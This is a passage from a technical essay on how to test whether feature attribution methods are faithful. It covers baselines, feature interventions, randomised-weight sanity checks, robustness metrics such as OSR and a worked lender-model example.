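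If the exact scores still differ between the two inputs, estimator error did not cause the difference. Even so, the quantity the method estimates may not answer the user's question.

### Changing the baseline

With a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated gradients of max(x₁, x₂) switch from x₁ to x₂ when the input changes from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the attributions are (0.51, 0) and (0.49, 0.02), so they no longer switch. The model and the inputs are the same, but x₁ is now larger than x₂ along all of the path to the first input and nearly all of the path to the second. All four attributions are exact. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of test models with known attributions, accordingly defines each correct attribution relative to a baseline.

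If a change in the scores disappears under another reasonable baseline, the analyst should report it only together with the baseline that produced it. If the change remains under every reasonable baseline, the choice of baseline isn't the cause. However, all the baselines could share a defect, such as creating inputs unlike any real data.

### Changing the feature itself

Of the tests that take little compute, the most informative one bypasses the attribution method. We change the feature by the same realistic amount at both inputs and record how the output changes. If the feature's effect differs between the inputs as the scores indicate, the model does treat them differently and the attribution should have changed. If the effect is the same but the scores differ, the scores don't measure the effect of this change. The test can also reveal a real difference between the inputs that a stable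 attribution misses.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, describe a simple version for one input, in which removing the highest-scoring feature should change the output most. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use a version for groups of features. They set random groups S of a fixed size to a baseline and correlate the sum of each group's scores with the fall in the output:

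$$\mu_F = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\Big)$$

Correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all ten times too large give the same correlation. The groups are also large. For handwritten digits, each group contains half of the pixels, so the altered images don't look like real digits and the network may respond to them unusually.

Changing one feature at a time can miss the effect of features that substitute for each other, as in the A-or-B network, so the analyst should also change likely substitutes together. When scores don't match effects, the software may have calculated the scores correctly, and the mistake may be in reading them as causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution. These become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers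 rarely state.

### A second route to the same quantity

Reporting two mathematically different methods, as proposed, doesn't help locate the cause of a change, because their estimands differ. Two methods with the same estimand have to agree. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions that DeepLIFT and ε-LRP both give the same scores as gradient times input for ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is zero. If the scores differ, either the network doesn't meet these conditions or the software has a fault.

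SmoothGrad also has two routes. If g is normal noise with standard deviation σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+g)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_i\,(f(x+g)-f(x))\big]$$

The left side averages gradients and the right side uses only the model's outputs, so comparing them can expose a fault in the gradient code. Agreement between them doesn't show that the smoothed slope is worth knowing.

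### Models with a planted mechanism

If doubts about the method remain, researchers can test it on a model whose mechanism they know. They can build the model by hand, as in *XAI-Units*, or use a transparent one such as a decision tree. They can also train a network on data that contain a planted clue, but then they have to check that the network learned to use it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made three versions of a dataset of photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

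They then made two copies of each test image, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients. For each attribution map, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Adding the watermark raised this ratio sharply for all the networks, including those trained on images without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

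Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structures in the image drive these attributions much more than what the network has learned. An attribution could therefore change a great deal when a conspicuous object enters the picture, even if the network never learned to use that object as a clue. But the network can still respond to the object. When half of the test images of each animal had a watermark, the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark did disturb their outputs, so some of the attribution it received may be faithful. Comparing each network's output with and without the watermark would show how much.

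The dispute depends on whether an attribution should be true to the data or to the model, and users of Shapley values also disagree about this. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the features responsible for the true label and those that influence the model's prediction. Clark and colleagues adopt a condition closer to the data standard, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues first formulated this condition in 2022.

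The two standards can conflict. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise, and the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the input is (4, 3), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (4, −3). The score of −3 for x₂ is a mistake under the association condition, since x₂ contains no information about the signal. It is correct as a description of the model, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. If the noise rises to 5, the scores become (6, −5) while the output stays at 1. This large change in the attribution is also correct under the model standard.

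A feature such as x₂ is called a suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) acknowledges that many methods give suppressors credit, but adds that variables together can contain information that none of them contains alone. In XOR, for example, if each input is on half the time, independently of the other, neither is associated with the output, yet the two together determine it. The association condition would make both inputs unimportant if it were applied to single features. Researchers therefore need a formal definition of correctness that covers suppressors and interactions before they can use a planted mechanism to test whether a method is right.

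Good results on planted mechanisms may not hold on real data either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that many benchmarks with known answers avoid realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, such as an object and its background. A method could do well on these benchmarks and still assign importance to the lighting in a real photograph.

### Networks with random weights

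A good attribution should change in a randomised control, unlike in a stability test. Adebayo and colleagues took an image network trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting from the output layer. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. A method whose maps depend so little on the learned weights can't help anyone debug the network.

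With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost at once. These methods multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the model is randomised, so a map can still look stable. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, where black is 0, every background pixel gets a score of 0 whatever the gradient is, so the digit always stands out.

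In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradients again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images biases such results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a sound method might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the maps for the two networks ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for each task, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

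This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network entirely. However, the evidence is mostly example images, and it doesn't make the method more informative on ordinary photographs, where its maps stayed the same. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the revised check may be too weak to help anyone choose between plain gradients and guided backpropagation, since both pass it.

Other objections concern the randomisation itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, and that the result depends on how the researcher draws the weights. A map could then change because the new network is erratic, even if the method does not track what the old one had learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises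 starting the randomisation at the output layer, because a faithful map may rightly keep some of its structure while the lower layers keep their learned weights. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would also pass the test, since its maps for the two networks would differ.

### A statistical test against random networks

A comparison with one random network could be a fluke. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The researcher chooses a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a circuit, and calculates

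$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where T_obs is the value for the trained network and T_b the value for randomised network b. The added ones keep the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold for any B. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and this requires that none of the 20 does as well as the trained network. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. An analyst who tests ten components and divides the 5% threshold by ten needs at least 199 controls.

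Comparing a trained model with copies that have random weights can overturn results that look strong. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT with accuracy well above chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than those copies. Random layers pass on much of the information already present in the words, so chance is the wrong baseline for claims about what the network computes.

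The type of control matters too. In a study of how Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, researchers isolated what the later layers add by randomising only those layers and keeping the learned word representations. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. With random layers on top, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained network's final layers did significantly better.

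For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons* suggests using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions as the test statistic T. But a faithful method describes a random network as well as a trained one, so T should be high for both and the p-value should be large. For example, the input gradient of a linear model matches the effect of each feature exactly, whatever the weights are. The test is therefore better suited to claims about what a network has learned, such as "this network switches from one feature to the other between these inputs", than to claims about a method's faithfulness.

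These controls don't have to take much computation. A network with random weights requires no training, and some alternatives, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, need at most one run of the network. Shuffling the labels takes more computation if the researcher has to train a new network for each control.

### Comparing inputs with matched outputs

Several researchers have tried to measure a method's reliability with a single number. Kiourti and colleagues start by reasonably objecting that stability tests often change an input slightly without checking how much the output changes, so an erratic network can make a faithful method look bad. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

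They therefore compare an input x only with inputs from the set

$$S = \big\{\tilde x : |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\; \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_2 \le \rho\big\}$$

where y is the class the network predicts for x, and F_y is its raw score (logit) for that class. The limits δ and ρ control how far the output and the input may move. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution a(x) and the attributions of these matched inputs:

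$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\lVert a(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert_2\big]$$

A lower value means a more robust method.

To find matched inputs, they train a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image under study. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" examples are about 1,500 copies of the image, so the generator learns to produce near copies. Two extra terms in its training loss are meant to control the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

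The match is loose in practice. In the example images, the logits can differ by as much as 5. If the other classes' logits stay the same, a fall of that size lowers a probability from 99.9% to about 87%. The published formula for the logit term also penalises gaps smaller than δ but not larger ones, so it pushes the generator away from an exact match.

Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the data. The accuracies were 99% and 69% for handwritten digits, 84% and 57% for small photographs, and 94.5% and 76.5% for chest X-rays. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks in each pair, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On the photographs, for instance, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other.

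They take the constant ranking as evidence that OSR measures the method and not the network. A simpler explanation could be that the formula compares raw scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten makes it look ten times as robust, and a ranking based partly on the size of the scores would also stay the same from one network to another. In addition, SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity.

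The max function is a direct test of the idea. The outputs at (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) are equal, so the two points match for any δ, although their correct gradients are 1.41 apart. If we draw matches evenly from all points that have an output of exactly 1.01 and lie within 0.05 of (1.01, 1.00), about 45% have x₂ as the larger variable, so the gradient's OSR is about 0.64. The measure penalizes the gradient for this difference, even though the variable that controls the output has changed.

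### Relative stability and the reliability index

The relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues, which divide the change in the attribution by a change in the input or in the model's behaviour, have the form

$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\lVert (a(x)-a(x'))/a(x)\big\rVert}{\max(\Delta,\,\epsilon_{\min})}$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Δ is the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal representation, or the change in its logits. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Higher values of the ratio mean less stability.

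The choice of Δ can change the result by orders of magnitude. Between the two inputs of the max example, the relative change is 2.8% in the Shapley values and 1.4% in the inputs, so the input version gives about 2. The outputs are equal, so the output version divides by ε_min and gives 28 if ε_min is 0.001. In a network that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), which equals the maximum for positive inputs, the first hidden unit falls from 0.01 to 0. That is a relative change of 100%, so the internal version gives about 0.028.

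The internal version gives the most sensible answer here because it reflects the change in the computation, but its result depends on how the network implements the function. For the gradient, every version needs a correction, because the numerator divides by the score of x₂ at the first input, which is 0.

Agarwal and colleagues compared attribution methods on three tabular datasets, with random scores as a control, and found that SmoothGrad was the most stable on average under the internal and output versions. A constant control would also have been informative, because if a method gives every input the same non-zero scores, the numerator is always 0 and the method gets the best possible result under all three versions.

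The reliability index in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* has the same weakness. It covers small shifts in the data, noise in the input, duplicated features, successive versions of the model and successive points in time. In each case, the index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ measures how far the attributions move. For the max example, the index is 0.41 for the gradient and 0.99 for the Shapley values. Dividing the gradient's attributions by ten would raise its index to 0.88.

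The paper acknowledges that a constant attribution gets the maximum score on its index but is useless. In one comparison, constant scores had a reliability over time of 1 and a usefulness for prediction (R²) of about 0, while gradient times input had a reliability of only 0.21 but a usefulness of 0.87. The paper concludes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends combining the index with a test of usefulness. That recommendation is sensible, but the comparison hardly supports the claim that reliability is necessary, since the most useful method was the least reliable over time. Random scores also drifted less over time than integrated gradients on all three datasets in the main benchmark.

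It helps to ask how two worthless methods would do on each test:

| Test | Same scores for every input | New random scores every time |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Pass | Fail |
| OSR, relative stability, reliability index | Best possible result | Usually poor |
| Random weights | Fail | Pass |
| Changing the feature | Fail, unless its effect is constant | Fail |

Reruns and random weights together would catch both methods. Changing the feature would usually catch either one without help from another test.

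### One attribution from start to finish

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant's risk as max(x₁, x₂), and an analyst can query the model but doesn't know this formula. Applicant A has the values (1.01, 1.00) and applicant B has (1.00, 1.01). The software runs SmoothGrad with 25 noisy copies of each input and σ = 0.01. It gives x₁ an attribution of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, although both applicants have the same risk score.

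The analyst reruns the method ten times for each applicant. Each applicant's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.085, and they average about 0.76 for A and 0.24 for B. The difference of 0.52 is more than 13 standard errors, so noise can't explain it. With 2,500 copies instead of 25, the noise falls to a tenth of its size and the averages stay the same.

SmoothGrad has no baseline, but σ is a similar choice. With σ = 0.1, the scores for x₁ are 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, so most of the difference disappears. The analyst then raises and lowers x₁ itself and divides the resulting change in the output by the total change in x₁:

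| Change to x₁ | Average slope for A | Average slope for B |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ±0.02 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ±0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The slopes for ±0.02 are very close to the original SmoothGrad scores, and those for ±0.1 are close to the scores with more noise. The model responds differently to the two applicants, but mainly when the input changes are small. SmoothGrad's second formula, which uses only outputs, also gives 0.76 and 0.24, so the gradient code is not at fault.

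The analyst could stop here, or check the software further by running it on two hand-built models, max(x₁, x₂) and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. The scores should flip for the first and stay at 0.5 for the second. Comparing the lender's model with random networks would instead test whether it learned to switch between the two inputs. The statistic would be the difference between A's and B's slopes for x₁. If none of 20 random networks showed as large a difference, the p-value would be 1/21.

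The change comes from the model and the method reports it correctly, but at a scale too small to be of much use to the applicants. If A lowers x₁ by 0.1, the risk falls by only 0.01, because x₂ becomes the larger number. If B does the same, the risk doesn't fall at all. Lowering both values by 0.1 reduces the risk by 0.1 for either applicant. The lender should therefore tell both applicants that the two values matter together, instead of giving each a different main reason.

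### What a report should state

Anyone reporting an unstable attribution should state whether the input, data, run, method or model changed. They should also define the quantity being estimated, including the baseline or noise level, and report the spread across reruns, how much the output changed, and whether the feature's measured effect changed with its attribution score. A pass threshold, such as the 0.8 overlap proposed for circuits, can't replace these details.

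*The Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report more when they make a general claim about a network. They should describe the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also state how much error the best explanation leaves, whether others fit equally well, which randomised controls they used, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. This information helps readers tell the paper's four failure modes apart.

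Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that leads to masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and a study confined to those data could not determine which. A report claiming that the neuron represents "male" should name a result that would refute the claim, such as the neuron staying inactive for a man who is not a doctor.

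For medical devices, Lago and colleagues, who all work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose a scorecard. This is a research proposal, not an FDA requirement. Its descriptive part covers the attribution method, the software, the intended users and task, known limitations and how the developers validated the method. Its quantitative part covers four criteria, in this order:

1. **Consistency** is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
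2. **Plausibility** is how well it matches what experts consider relevant.
3. **Fidelity** is how well it matches what the model uses.
4. **Usefulness** is whether it helps medical professionals do the task better or faster.

They demonstrated the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. When they lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the images, the heat maps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Maps from Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to measure their effect, matched the lesions better than maps from Eigen CAM, the other method they used.

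One of their fidelity examples is doubtful. They removed the most highlighted area of an image, and the prediction stayed the same while the heat map changed a lot. They read this as a sign of higher fidelity. But the prediction may not have depended on that area, or the network may have had a substitute for it, and the changed heat map doesn't show which.

The framework sets no pass marks and leaves developers to justify their own for each use. It requires a method to pass the first three criteria before doctors test its usefulness, which saves the doctors' time. For an audit, though, this order has the same drawback as testing reliability before validity, since a correct gradient can fail on consistency before anyone checks its fidelity. Lago and colleagues describe a map that correctly shows a flawed classifier relying on patient information in the background of an image. Such a map would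 fail on plausibility, although an auditor needs to see it. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity first and treat low consistency or plausibility as a reason to investigate the model.
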